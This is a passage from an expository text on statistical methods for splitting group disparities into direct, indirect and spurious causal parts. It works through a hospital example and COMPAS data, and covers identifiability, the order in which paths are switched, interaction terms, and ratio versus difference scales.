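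Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. The effect of AZT with the painkiller route blocked is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. The effect with the antibiotics route blocked is not identifiable, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics.

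Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path effect is equivalent to one in which only arrows out of X are blocked. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the rule that each of these arrows can carry only one value of X. This limits how finely the indirect part can be divided. In the hospital example there are four paths but only three arrows out of X, so only three parts can be recovered. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the same case as a chain that switches one path at a time. Every value in the chain can be computed from the data except the middle one, where one of the two paths through the earlier mediator has been switched and the other has not. With ten mediators in a fixed order, there could be 1,024 paths but only 11 arrows out of X.

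Recording another variable can seem to make an effect unidentifiable when the effect was already unidentifiable without it. If chronic illness affects both severity and death and varies among patients of the same group and age, it was a hidden common cause of the two before anyone recorded it, and the simpler analysis gave an answer only because its graph wrongly left it out. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) objects that more information should be better, and proposes another definition of path effects that avoids the problem.

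### Fairness by chosen paths

The limit matters because several definitions of fairness depend on single paths. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along "disallowed" paths, and leave the choice of those paths to people who know the field. For example, sex may reasonably affect hiring through a physical fitness test on a building site but not in an accounting firm. If only the direct path is disallowed, the definition matches a US appeals court's 1996 question of whether an employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

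They then look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the effect along the disallowed paths is zero or within a set tolerance. Predictions should come from this distribution. But new applicants come from the real world, so the method must first map each of them into the fair one. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this as a key difficulty and proposes changes to the procedure.

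Chiappa's 2019 proposal also uses path-specific effects to measure mechanisms that may be discriminatory, according to Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. In their example of criminal risk scores, an analyst can treat the direct path from age to the score as unfair and the path through criminal records as fair, or can treat the path through prior offences as the unfair one.

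A court or regulator could well disallow a path that has a recanting witness. In the hospital, it might object to doctors giving chronically ill patients worse care but accept that chronic illness makes people arrive sicker. No data could show the size of the objectionable effect. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier method for applying an improvised correction in such cases. They prefer no correction until someone finds a better method or a justified assumption, because a wrong correction can leave the discrimination in place. An alternative is to disallow only combinations of paths that the data can separate. Both two-mediator examples in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) do this. One constrains the path through the later mediator alone, and the other constrains all paths that begin with the earlier mediator.

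### Splitting the spurious part by confounder

The spurious part can also be divided, although confounders do not lie on a path from X. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, start from a slightly different quantity, which compares a group with the whole population:

E[Y | X = x] − E[Y(x)]

The size of each spurious step in the population-level split described earlier is the average outcome of people who actually have X = x, minus the average outcome if everybody had X = x.

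To divide it, they arrange the confounders so that causes come before their effects. They then give the confounders the distribution of the whole population, one after another. After the first i of them, the average outcome is

Σ_z E[Y | x, z] × P(later confounders | first i confounders, x) × P(first i confounders)

Each drop from one average to the next is the contribution of one confounder. One example has two confounders, Z1 and Z2, each equal to 0 or 1. Z1 makes Z2 more likely, both make membership of group x1 more likely, and the outcome is X + Z1 + Z2. The average outcome is 2.24 in group x1 and would be 2 if everybody were in x1. Giving Z1 its population distribution lowers the average from 2.24 to about 2.10, and doing the same for Z2 lowers it to 2. So Z1 contributes about 0.14 of the 0.24 difference and Z2 about 0.10.

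The order matters because Z2 depends on both Z1 and its own background variable, so that background variable determines Z2 only once Z1 is known. The paper shows that the contributions are not identifiable if the order runs against the causal arrows. An analyst who wants this split must therefore know how the confounders influence one another, which the three-part split does not require.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to the COMPAS data from Broward County. The program classified White people as high-risk 2.6 percentage points less often than it would have classified the whole population if everybody had been White. Sex accounts for 0.4 points (±0.2) and age for 2.2 points (±0.4), about 85% of the total. If the graph is right, most of the confounding comes from the age difference between the racial groups, but the calculation cannot show why the groups differ in age.

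### When the assumptions fail

If a hidden cause is plausible, the analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to find how strong it would have to be to change the result. If the unrecorded frailty adds a fixed number of points to a patient's risk of death, the error in the direct part is that number multiplied by the difference in frailty between the groups, among patients of the same age and severity. The indirect part has the opposite error, because their sum of 9.75 points is still right.

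Suppose frailty adds 20 points of risk. If frail patients are 10 percentage points less common in group x1 at the same age and severity, the estimate of the direct part is 2 points too low. The true direct part would then be 7.25 points and the indirect part 2.5. For the direct part to be zero, frailty would have to be about 26 points more common in group x1, which is a large difference between patients of the same age and severity. Even if the groups are equally frail overall, frailty could be less common among severe cases in group x1 if membership of x1 itself makes patients more likely to arrive severely ill, because a smaller share of that group's severe cases would then be due to frailty.

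Another response is to report the range of values that the data allow. Rho and colleagues do this with a Bayesian method for categorical data. A search algorithm first finds causal graphs that fit the independencies in the data, and the analyst discards those that make no sense, such as a graph in which prior offences affect a person's age. The method then draws thousands of complete models that could have generated the data, each with its own hidden variables and functions. It computes the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each model and reports the middle 95% of the results.

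This is feasible because the hidden variables need only a limited number of states. When a hidden cause affects four binary variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states are enough to reproduce any observed distribution together with the effect of interest. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

Rho and colleagues define a high COMPAS score as one above 5 out of 10. The table gives their intervals in percentage points and flips the sign of the direct effect so that the parts add up to the total disparity.

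| Groups compared | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American people with all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| People over 30 with people under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men with women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

Hidden common causes can leave wide intervals for the parts of a disparity. In the age results, the interval for the direct part is about 42 points wide, and the interval for the spurious part is about 58 points wide and includes zero. The race interval is only about 4 points wide, but that precision comes from Rho and colleagues' graph, which has no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect parts are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious part must equal the whole disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS includes such paths, and with that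 graph the same data would not support the same conclusion.

The intervals are also not worst-case limits. When the data cannot distinguish between two models, the weight each receives depends on the starting probabilities the analyst gave to the hidden variables, and more data will not change that. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values.

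Even when all the assumptions hold, they support averages over groups, not statements about particular people. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the total effect of X among people who share a mediator value is generally not identifiable, because it depends on what the same people's mediators would have been under the other value of X. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies the share of individuals whom a treatment harms along each path, and finds that even a randomised trial gives only bounds on it. In the paper's example, the direct path harms half of the population and benefits the other half, and the indirect path does the reverse, so nobody is worse off overall and the average direct and indirect effects are both zero. Those averages are consistent with the direct path harming any share of the population from none to half.

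## When the size of a part depends on the order

The hospital's gap of 5.7 percentage points was split by switching the direct path first, then the indirect path, then the spurious one. The standard fairness model does not require this order. The three paths can be switched in six orders, and the parts add up to the same gap in each. If the spurious path goes first, for example, the risk falls from 10.5% to ψ(0,0,1) = 8.4%, because the patients now have the ages of group x1. Switching the indirect path then raises it to ψ(0,1,1) = 10.8%, and switching the direct path raises it to 16.2%.

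| Order of switching | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect, spurious | +5.25 | +4.5 | −4.05 |
| Direct, spurious, indirect | +5.25 | +3.6 | −3.15 |
| Indirect, direct, spurious | +6.75 | +3.0 | −4.05 |
| Indirect, spurious, direct | +5.4 | +3.0 | −2.7 |
| Spurious, direct, indirect | +4.2 | +3.6 | −2.1 |
| Spurious, indirect, direct | +5.4 | +2.4 | −2.1 |
| Average of the six | +5.375 | +3.35 | −3.025 |

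The indirect and spurious parts are almost twice as large in some orders as in others. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presents both versions of Zhang and Bareinboim's causal explanation formula. One version corresponds to the first row of the table and the other to the sixth, so an analyst could cite the same theorem for a spurious part of −4.05 points or −2.1 points.

The rows differ because they describe different patients. The direct part of 5.25 points applies to group x0's patients, while the 5.4 points are the extra risk that group x1's actual patients face, given their own ages and illnesses. Someone investigating a complaint from group x1 would probably want the 5.4 figure. The values 4.2 and 6.75 are harder to justify, since they describe patients of one group with the illnesses they would have had as members of the other.

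### When the order changes the conclusion

In the hospital example, every part keeps its sign in all six orders because the model multiplies positive factors. In real data, a part's sign can change with the order. The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition has only two parts, explained and unexplained, and therefore two orders. Economists call choosing between them the choice of a reference group. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where this choice reverses the sign of a part.

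One study compared in-hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset of 3,429 intensive care patients. In one subset, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Under the regression fitted to women, differences in age, vital signs and type of unit accounted for +2.1 points of that gap. Under the regression fitted to men, they accounted for −0.7 points. The first result suggests that men arrived in worse condition than women, and the second that they arrived in slightly better condition.

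But the −0.7 has a standard error of 1.1, so this example is weaker than it looks. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets, but in only two of those 27 was either estimate distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Sign changes were more common with more flexible models. With TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained for tables of data, the counts were 76 and 19. The 139 subsets are not independent, because 100 of them are random samples from the same patients. Quintero and colleagues also prove that reversals can occur without sampling error. The explained part changes sign if the characteristics that distinguish the groups raise the outcome on balance in one group and lower it in the other. A larger dataset would not prevent these reversals, and Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions.

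### Averaging over the orders

A common response is to average each part's size over all possible orders. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order, and that this average corresponds to the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) uses Shapley values to divide the disparity in a model's predictions among causal paths.

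The averages in the bottom row of the table add up to 5.7 points and treat the three pathways alike. Averaging also prevents an analyst from choosing the order that gives the most convenient answer. But the average for the direct part, 5.375 points, is not the extra risk that any group of patients faces in any of the scenarios, and it hides the range from 4.2 to 6.75. Averaging hides more when a part is positive in one order and negative in another. A part that is +10 points in one order and −8 in another has the same average as a part that is +1 in both. Quintero and colleagues object to averaging for this reason.

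Mediation analysts face the same choice when they divide up the effect of a treatment. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) count 24 valid ways to split an effect among the four paths through and around two mediators. They propose averaging over all 24 but advise also reporting how much the components vary. The averaged effects are what a particular randomised experiment would show if there is one mediator, but they know of no comparably intuitive meaning for two or more.

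### Interaction of pathways

The order matters because the size of one part depends on whether another path has already been switched. In the hospital, the indirect part for group x0's patients is 3 points before the direct path is switched and 4.5 points after. The extra 1.5 points appear only when both paths are switched, and a fixed order assigns them to whichever path is switched later.

An extreme example comes from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie and is retold in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*. A drug activates proteins in the body, and the disease is cured only when the drug and the activated proteins act together. Switching either the direct or the indirect path alone has no effect, so the path switched second gets credit for the entire cure.

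Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, proposes to measure every part from the same starting point, ψ(0,0,0), and to report the interactions as separate terms. The direct–indirect interaction is the direct effect with the mediators at x1, minus the direct effect with the mediators at x0:

[ψ(1,1,0) − ψ(0,1,0)] − [ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(0,0,0)]

In the hospital this is 6.75 − 5.25 = 1.5 points. It has the same form as the "mediated interaction" in an earlier decomposition by Tyler VanderWeele, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes. The total–spurious interaction compares the total effect of X, through the direct and indirect paths together, between the people of the two groups:

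[ψ(1,1,1) − ψ(0,0,1)] − [ψ(1,1,0) − ψ(0,0,0)]

The total–spurious term here is 7.8 − 9.75 = −1.95 points. Being in group x1 adds less risk among that group's actual patients because they are younger. With these two terms, the gap has five components: 5.25 direct, 3 indirect, 1.5 direct–indirect, −2.1 spurious and −1.95 total–spurious. All the changes now run from x0 to x1, and the minus signs in the older formula disappear.

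The total–spurious term can be divided further, which gives seven components:

| Term | Definition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(0,0,0) | +5.25 |
| Indirect | ψ(0,1,0) − ψ(0,0,0) | +3.0 |
| Spurious | ψ(0,0,1) − ψ(0,0,0) | −2.1 |
| Direct–indirect | [ψ(1,1,0) − ψ(0,1,0)] − [ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(0,0,0)] | +1.5 |
| Direct–spurious | [ψ(1,0,1) − ψ(0,0,1)] − [ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(0,0,0)] | −1.05 |
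| Indirect–spurious | [ψ(0,1,1) − ψ(0,0,1)] − [ψ(0,1,0) − ψ(0,0,0)] | −0.6 |
| Direct–indirect–spurious | direct–indirect term for the people of group x1, minus the same term for group x0 | −0.3 |
| Total disparity | ψ(1,1,1) − ψ(0,0,0) | +5.7 |

Averaging over orders divides each interaction equally among the pathways involved. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes this property of Shapley values for shares of variance. The average direct part is therefore 5.25 plus half of 1.5, minus half of 1.05, minus a third of 0.3, which equals 5.375.

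An interaction between pathways requires more than an interaction between variables. Suppose severe illness is more dangerous for members of x1, but membership does not affect who becomes severely ill. The direct effect still varies with severity, but the direct–indirect term is zero because there is no indirect path. Likewise, the total–spurious term is zero if the groups have the same mix of confounders. The terms also depend on the scale, since the hospital's parts would be the same in every order if they were expressed as ratios.

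The seven-term split needs all six mixed values of ψ, while a single order needs only two, so the seven-term split requires the groups to overlap in both directions. The analyst must also still choose a starting point. If the analyst starts from group x1 instead, with signs flipped for comparison, the direct, indirect and spurious parts are 5.4, 3.6 and −4.05 points, and the interactions add up to +0.75 points instead of −0.45. Plečko's 2026 paper on survival goes back to the fixed order of direct, indirect and spurious, without interaction terms, perhaps because seven numbers are hard to explain.

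### Testing whether an interaction is there

To keep the split short, Plečko suggests dropping interactions that are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The analyst estimates the total–spurious and direct–indirect terms with their 95% confidence intervals, tests each against zero, and keeps those that differ significantly. If neither does, only the direct, indirect and spurious parts remain. The same procedure works for the seven-term split.

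If the outcome equals a function of X and the confounders plus a function of the mediators and the confounders, the direct–indirect term must be zero. A nonzero term therefore proves that X and the mediators interact, provided the causal graph is right, but they may also interact when the term is zero.

Plečko tested the four interactions in the table above, plus the total–spurious interaction, on each of ten public datasets. Four of the datasets compare people by race or sex, while the others cover questions such as how alcohol content affects wine quality. Of the 50 tests, 10 were significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected if there were no interactions. Three remained significant after a correction for multiple testing that limited the expected share of false findings to 5%. Eight of the original ten involved the total–spurious or direct–indirect interaction, and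 none involved the three-way interaction. The COMPAS data showed no significant interactions, but census data on sex and income and intensive care data on race and death each showed two.

He concludes that analysts may often be able to use the shorter split. That is reasonable given how often the tests reject, but rejection rates are weak evidence of how often pathways interact. An interaction is a difference between differences, so it is usually harder to estimate than the parts. In his simulations, which used 500 to 8,000 records, the tests detected more interactions as the samples grew but still missed some at 8,000. Dropping a real interaction can also leave parts that don't add up to the gap. If a small study of the hospital found neither term significant and dropped both, its report would list parts of 5.25, 3 and −2.1 points, which add up to 6.15 instead of the gap of 5.7.

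Even an unlimited sample may not reveal an interaction. In an example by Plečko, X and a confounder Z are independent coin flips, the mediator W is 1 under x0 and 0 under x1, and the outcome is

Y = (2Z − 1)·X·W

The outcome is X·W for the half of the population with Z = 1 and −X·W for everyone else. In the Z = 1 half, the direct effect of X is 1 with the mediator W at its x0 value and 0 with W at its x1 value, so the direct–indirect interaction is −1. In the other half, the interaction is +1. The interaction averages exactly zero in both groups being compared, although the effect of X depends entirely on W.

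The example as stated could not be tested, because nobody in group x1 has W = 1, which violates the overlap assumption. But the interactions would cancel even with overlap. If W were 1 for 80% of people under x0 and 20% under x1, the interactions would be −0.6 and +0.6, which still average to zero. Testing separately within levels of Z would detect these interactions. Plečko recommends such finer tests, though they require correcting for more tests.

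### Small gaps and percentages

Parts of opposite sign can also nearly cancel. Suppose the hospital eliminates the direct effect, so that the factor of 1.5 becomes 1. The risk in group x1 falls from 16.2% to 10.8%, and the gap shrinks to 0.3 points. This gap is the sum of an indirect part of +3 points and a spurious part of −2.7 points.

As a share of the gap, the indirect part is now 1,000% and the spurious part −900%. These percentages are also very unstable. If 16% of group x1 were older instead of 20%, the gap would be −0.06 points. The indirect part would still be +3 points, but its share would be −5,000%. Chance alone could easily shift an estimate of the gap by that much, and when the gap may be on either side of zero, even the sign of the percentage is arbitrary.

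This problem occurs in published studies. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, one association between parents' and children's questionnaire scores consists of a direct effect of −0.18 and an indirect effect of 0.20, for a total of 0.02. The indirect share would be 1,000%, but because the published figures are rounded to two decimals, it could be anything from about 800% to 1,300%, even before accounting for sampling error.

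*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review, found that more than a third of its studies reported the indirect effect as a proportion of the total effect. It cites simulations in which this proportion was unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, yet 21 of the papers that reported it had samples that small. It also warns that a large proportion of a trivial effect is still trivial. In these cases, it suggests reporting the indirect effect itself with a confidence interval. The R package *manymome* calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

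Checking signs does not address every source of instability. *Decomposing mental health inequities* compared ethnic minority women in the UK with the rest of the population and found a clear gap of 1.83 points on a mental health score. Differences in characteristics such as home ownership accounted for 85% of the gap in its main model, but only 38% in another specification.

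## Splitting a ratio

Patients in the hospital's group x1 die within a year about one and a half times as often as patients in group x0, since 16.2% divided by 10.5% is 1.543. To split this ratio, we take the same chain of ψ values as before, but divide neighbouring values instead of subtracting them:

direct factor = ψ(1,0,0) / ψ(0,0,0)

indirect factor = ψ(1,1,0) / ψ(1,0,0)

spurious factor = ψ(1,1,1) / ψ(1,1,0)

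The proof that the factors multiply to the observed ratio takes one line, because the two middle values cancel:

[ψ(1,0,0) / ψ(0,0,0)] × [ψ(1,1,0) / ψ(1,0,0)] × [ψ(1,1,1) / ψ(1,1,0)] = ψ(1,1,1) / ψ(0,0,0)

Plečko gives this result in his 2026 paper on survival, where he needs it for hazard ratios, but it holds for any outcome whose averages are above zero. It uses the same ψ values as the split of the difference, so it requires no further causal assumptions.

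In the hospital, the direct factor is 15.75 / 10.5 = 1.5, so the direct path raises the risk by 50%. The indirect factor is 20.25 / 15.75 = 1.286, so the indirect path raises it by a further 29%. The spurious factor is 16.2 / 20.25 = 0.8, so the age difference then lowers it by 20%. The product of the three factors is 1.543.

Plečko's own formula again measures the indirect and spurious effects backwards, so it has reciprocals where the formula for differences has minus signs:

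observed ratio = x-DR(x0→x1 | x0) × 1 / x-IR(x1→x0 | x0) × 1 / x-SR(x1→x0)

In this form, the hospital's indirect and spurious ratios are 0.778 and 1.25, the reciprocals of 1.286 and 0.8.

### Interaction depends on the scale

The hospital's direct part ranged from 4.2 to 6.75 points as a difference, depending on the order of switching, but as a ratio it is 1.5 in all six orders. All three factors of the ratio stay the same across orders because every ψ in the hospital is a product of three factors, and switching one path replaces only one of them.

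Now suppose the risks add instead of multiplying:

P(Y = 1) = 0.05 + 0.03·X + 0.04·Z + 0.10·W

The shares of older and severely ill patients stay as they were. Group x0 then has a risk of 9% and group x1 a risk of 12.8%.

| Part | Difference, any order | Ratio, in the order direct, indirect, spurious | Ratio, in the order spurious, indirect, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +3.0 points | 1.333 | 1.306 |
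| Indirect | +2.0 points | 1.167 | 1.256 |
| Spurious | −1.2 points | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Total | +3.8 points | 1.422 | 1.422 |

This time the order matters for the ratio but not for the difference. The direct path always adds 3 percentage points, which is a 33% increase from a risk of 9% but a 31% increase from 9.8%, the risk after the other two paths have switched.

If two paths both change the average risk, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. For example, if the direct path adds the same number of percentage points before and after the indirect path has changed the risk, it must multiply the risk by a different factor in each case. A claim about whether paths interact is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (Jansen, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical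 treatments. If a patient characteristic affects the outcome but does not change the treatment's effect as a difference, it must change the effect as a ratio.

Real data may not settle which scale is simpler. Kenah (2025), in *Rothman diagrams*, uses a study of 1,314 women in Newcastle, England. Researchers recorded whether the women smoked in the early 1970s and checked 20 years later whether they were still alive. Among women aged 18 to 64, 18.2% of smokers and 12.1% of non-smokers had died, a difference of 6.1 points and a ratio of 1.51. Among older women, 85.7% of smokers and 85.5% of non-smokers had died, a difference of 0.2 points and a ratio of 1.00. The effect of smoking looks weaker in older women on either scale. But a test for interaction between smoking and age gives a p-value of 0.30 for the difference and 0.01 for the ratio, so whether an analyst reports an interaction could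 depend on the scale they use.

The 0.30 is weak evidence that the difference is constant, because only 49 of the older women smoked. Kenah argues that some variation between subgroups is normal on any scale, and that a single figure for all of them is best understood as an approximation.

The ratio also depends on whether the hospital reports deaths or survival. For survival, the ratio between the groups is 83.8% / 89.5% = 0.936, which is not the reciprocal of the 1.543 for deaths. The split of the survival ratio again depends on the order in which the paths are switched. Its spurious factor is 1.051 if the spurious path switches last and 1.023 if it switches first, whereas for deaths the spurious factor was 0.8 in every order. For a difference, changing from deaths to survival only reverses the sign.

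### When to use a ratio and when a difference

A difference shows how many people are affected. The hospital's direct part of 5.25 points means that about 53 more of every 1,000 patients in group x0 would die if the hospital treated them as members of group x1. The factor of 1.5 alone does not give that number, which also depends on the starting risk. If the starting risk were 0.1%, the same factor would mean one extra death for every 2,000 patients. Anyone deciding where to spend money or staff time therefore needs the difference.

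A ratio makes disparities in rare outcomes easier to see. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that cuts mortality from 3% to 1%. Untreated patients die three times as often, although the difference of 2 percentage points may look minor. Boughdiri and colleagues note that clinical guidelines recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

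A ratio can also describe groups with different starting risks more briefly than a difference can, but only if the risks multiply. In the original hospital, the direct part is 3.5 points for younger patients and 7 for older ones, while the direct factor is 1.5 for both. In the additive version, the direct path adds 3 points for every patient, while the factor ranges from 1.6 for younger patients who are not severely ill to 1.16 for severely ill older patients.

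If the order of switching stays the same, the choice between a difference and a ratio cannot change the direction of a part, because a step that raises the average gives a positive difference and a factor above 1. The choice can change which part looks bigger. For example, if the average risk went from 10% to 15% when the direct path switched, and then to 21% when the indirect path switched, the indirect part would be larger as a difference (6 points against 5) but smaller as a ratio (1.4 against 1.5). The simplest safeguard is to publish the four ψ values, so that readers can calculate either version.

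### Averages of logarithms

Plečko's 2024 paper on interactions splits a ratio differently. Let p(x, z, w) be the risk of the outcome for people with attribute x, confounders z and mediators w. Plečko replaces the outcome in ψ with the logarithm of this risk, so the parts are differences between average logarithms and add up in the usual way. Raising e to the power of each part turns it into a factor.

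In the hospital, the direct path adds log 1.5 to every patient's log risk, so the direct factor is still 1.5. Severe illness adds log 3, and the share of patients who are severely ill is 20 percentage points higher under x1, so the indirect factor is 3^0.2 = 1.246. Being older adds log 2, and the share of patients who are older is 30 percentage points lower in group x1, so the spurious factor is 2^−0.3 = 0.812. The product of the three factors is 1.518, but the observed ratio is 1.543.

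This is because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean. The geometric mean risk is 8.8% in group x0 and 13.4% in group x1, and neither figure is the share of patients who die. The ratio of the two is 1.518.

This total also depends on what the hospital records. If it recorded severity but not age, p would be an average over older and younger patients, and the total would be 1.495 for the same patients and deaths, while the observed ratio would stay at 1.543. Very low risks also cause problems. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and Plečko's estimator contains a correction that divides each prediction error by the predicted risk, so a few low-risk patients can strongly influence the result.

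Plečko has a reason for accepting these drawbacks. He wants a measure of direct–indirect interaction that signals none whenever the log risk contains no term combining X with the mediators. On the difference scale, the corresponding measure has this property. He argues that on the ratio scale a ratio of averages does not, and he offers an example in which the log risk is

log p = X + XZ + W − 3

Z is a fair coin independent of X, and W is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.1·X. Dividing the direct risk ratio with W as it would be under x0 by the direct risk ratio with W as it would be under x1 gives 0.73, whereas a value of 1 would mean no interaction.

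The 0.73 comes from an arithmetic error. One denominator contains 3e^−2 where his earlier line gives 2e^−2. With the correct figure, both direct risk ratios are 5.05 and their quotient is exactly 1. The quotient has to be 1 because W does not depend on Z in this example. The average risk is therefore a factor involving X and Z times a factor involving W, and the W factor cancels from each ratio.

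His claim still holds, as a small change to the example shows. The log risk stays the same, but W is now 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6·XZ, so X raises W only for people with Z = 1.

| Mediator | Risk with direct path at x0 | Risk with direct path at x1 | Direct risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| W as under x0 | 6.7% | 33.8% | 5.05 |
| W as under x1 | 9.3% | 52.8% | 5.70 |

The direct path multiplies the risk by e, about 2.7, for people with Z = 0 and by e², about 7.4, for people with Z = 1. W does not change either factor. The ratio for the whole population is an average of the two, with each half weighted by its risk before the direct path switches. With W as under x0, the two halves have the same starting risk, so the ratio is 5.05. With W as under x1, people with Z = 1 account for 64% of the starting risk, so their larger factor gets more weight and the ratio is 5.70. Averaging logarithms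 instead gives every person equal weight, so the average direct effect is 1.5 on the log scale, a factor of 4.48, in both rows.

So the average of logarithms is better for finding out whether X and W act together in the formula for the risk, but it is poorly suited to explaining an observed ratio, because its parts do not multiply to that ratio. The rise from 5.05 to 5.70 is also correct, since deaths in this population would be 5.70 times as common if the direct path switched after the mediators had changed. Plečko himself uses ratios of averages in his 2026 paper.

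### Odds ratios

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Many studies report odds ratios because each coefficient in logistic regression, the usual model for outcomes with two values, is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The model also keeps predicted risks between 0 and 100%. Multiplying a risk of 70% by 1.5 would give an impossible 105%, but applying an odds ratio of 1.5 gives 78%.

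We can convert every ψ in the chain to odds and divide neighbouring values as before. The hospital's direct, indirect and spurious factors become 1.593, 1.358 and 0.761, and they multiply to the observed odds ratio of 1.65. The difficulty comes when analysts compare such figures with the coefficients of a regression, because the odds ratio is not collapsible. A collapsible measure has a value for the whole population that is a weighted average of its values in subgroups. Take two groups, each with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients, so that nothing confounds the comparison:

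| Patients | Risk in group x0 | Risk in group x1 | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| High-risk | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| All | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.33 | 5.44 |

The overall difference is the plain average of the subgroup differences. The overall risk ratio of 2.33 is a weighted average of the subgroup risk ratios, 5.0 and 1.8, with weights proportional to the risks of 10% and 50% in group x0. But the overall odds ratio of 5.44 cannot be a weighted average of the subgroup odds ratios, which are both 9. Jansen and colleagues call the difference "directly collapsible" because its weights are the subgroups' shares of the population. The risk ratio is collapsible with other weights, and the odds ratio and hazard ratio are not collapsible.

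Kenah explains this with a diagram that plots each subgroup as a point, with its risk in group x0 on the horizontal axis and its risk in group x1 on the vertical axis. Points with the same risk difference lie on a straight line, as do points with the same risk ratio. Points with the same odds ratio lie on a curve, unless the odds ratio is 1. Mixing two subgroups gives a point on the straight segment between them, so if they have the same risk difference or risk ratio, the mixture has it too. If they have the same odds ratio, other than 1, but different risks, the segment leaves the curve and the mixture's odds ratio is closer to 1.

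In the Newcastle data, a logistic regression that assumes the same odds ratio for smoking at all ages estimates it at 1.537. The same model gives an odds ratio of 1.229 when averaged over a population with about half of the women in each of two age groups. With four age groups, averaging can lower the odds ratio from 1.514 to 1.105. These gaps are large because age strongly affects the risk of death.

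For the same reason, the direct effect could multiply every patient's odds of death by the same number at two hospitals, and their direct odds ratios could still differ just because one hospital treats a wider mix of patients.

Analysts often estimate the indirect effect by fitting one regression of the outcome on X and another that adds the mediator, then taking the drop in the coefficient of X. Non-collapsibility makes this shortcut unreliable. Suppose that being high-risk in the table above is a mediator but X has no influence on it, so there is no indirect effect. The odds ratio for X still rises from 5.44 to 9 when the mediator enters the regression, which would suggest an indirect factor of 5.44 / 9 = 0.6. This artificial rise can hide a real indirect effect that is in the same direction as the direct one. According to *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016), the shortcut generally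 underestimates the indirect effect in logistic regression, so a drop in the coefficient is evidence of mediation, but the absence of a drop is not evidence against it.

### Formulas for logistic regression

Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt published formulas in 2010 that avoid this comparison. They start with two regressions, which in the notation used here, with X as 0 or 1, are

log odds of Y = θ0 + θ1·X + θ2·W + θ3·XW + θ4·Z

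average of W = β0 + β1·X + β2·Z

The mediator W is continuous, and its deviations from the second line follow a normal distribution with variance σ². For people with the same Z, the odds ratios are then approximately

log(direct odds ratio) ≈ θ1 + θ3(β0 + β2·Z + θ2σ²) + ½θ3²σ²

log(indirect odds ratio) ≈ (θ2 + θ3)β1

When X and W do not interact, θ3 is zero, the direct odds ratio is exp(θ1), and the indirect odds ratio is exp(θ2β1). Here β1 is the effect of X on the mediator, and θ2 is the effect of the mediator on the log odds.

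If an outcome is rare, the probability that it does not happen is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the risk. The risk is then approximately e raised to a linear expression in W. For a normal variable W with mean m and variance σ², the average of e^(kW) is e^(km + k²σ²/2), so each average in the chain has a simple formula. Dividing neighbouring averages gives the two results above.

VanderWeele notes that researchers often use 10% as the limit for "rare". *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome* (2018) points out that the outcome must be rare at every combination of exposure and mediator, not just on average. The hospital example is far from meeting this condition, since 45% of the older, severely ill patients in group x1 die. Its direct odds ratio is 1.593, well above the direct risk ratio of 1.5. If every risk were a tenth as large, the direct odds ratio would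 be 1.508. In the table of low-risk and high-risk patients, where the outcome is common, a formula that calculates the direct odds ratio from the coefficient of X gives 9, but the true figure for the population is 5.44.

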